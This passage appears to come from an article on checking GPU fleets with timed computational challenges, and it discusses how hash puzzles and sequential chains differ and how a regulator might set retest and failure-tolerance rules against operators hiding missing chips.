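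Some calculations cause false alarms even on a cool chip. Monfared and colleagues also tried puzzles in which the GPU searches for an input whose hash meets a set condition. The solving time is random, with an exponential distribution, so e⁻², or 13.5 percent, of honest chips would miss a deadline of twice the average. A long chain of calculations, each using the previous result, takes a much more predictable time.

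Suppose 0.5 percent of chips miss the deadline for innocent reasons, which is 50 in a fleet of 10,000. Any retest has to cover the whole fleet, because if the regulator retested only the chips that failed, the others would be free to answer for them. An operator with 1,000 missing chips could then blame its 1,000 failures on the cooling system and pass every retest. The regulator could also tolerate a fixed number of failures. With a limit of 71, three standard deviations above the expected 50, it would rarely accuse an honest operator, but an operator that kept its other chips in perfect condition could hide 71 missing ones.
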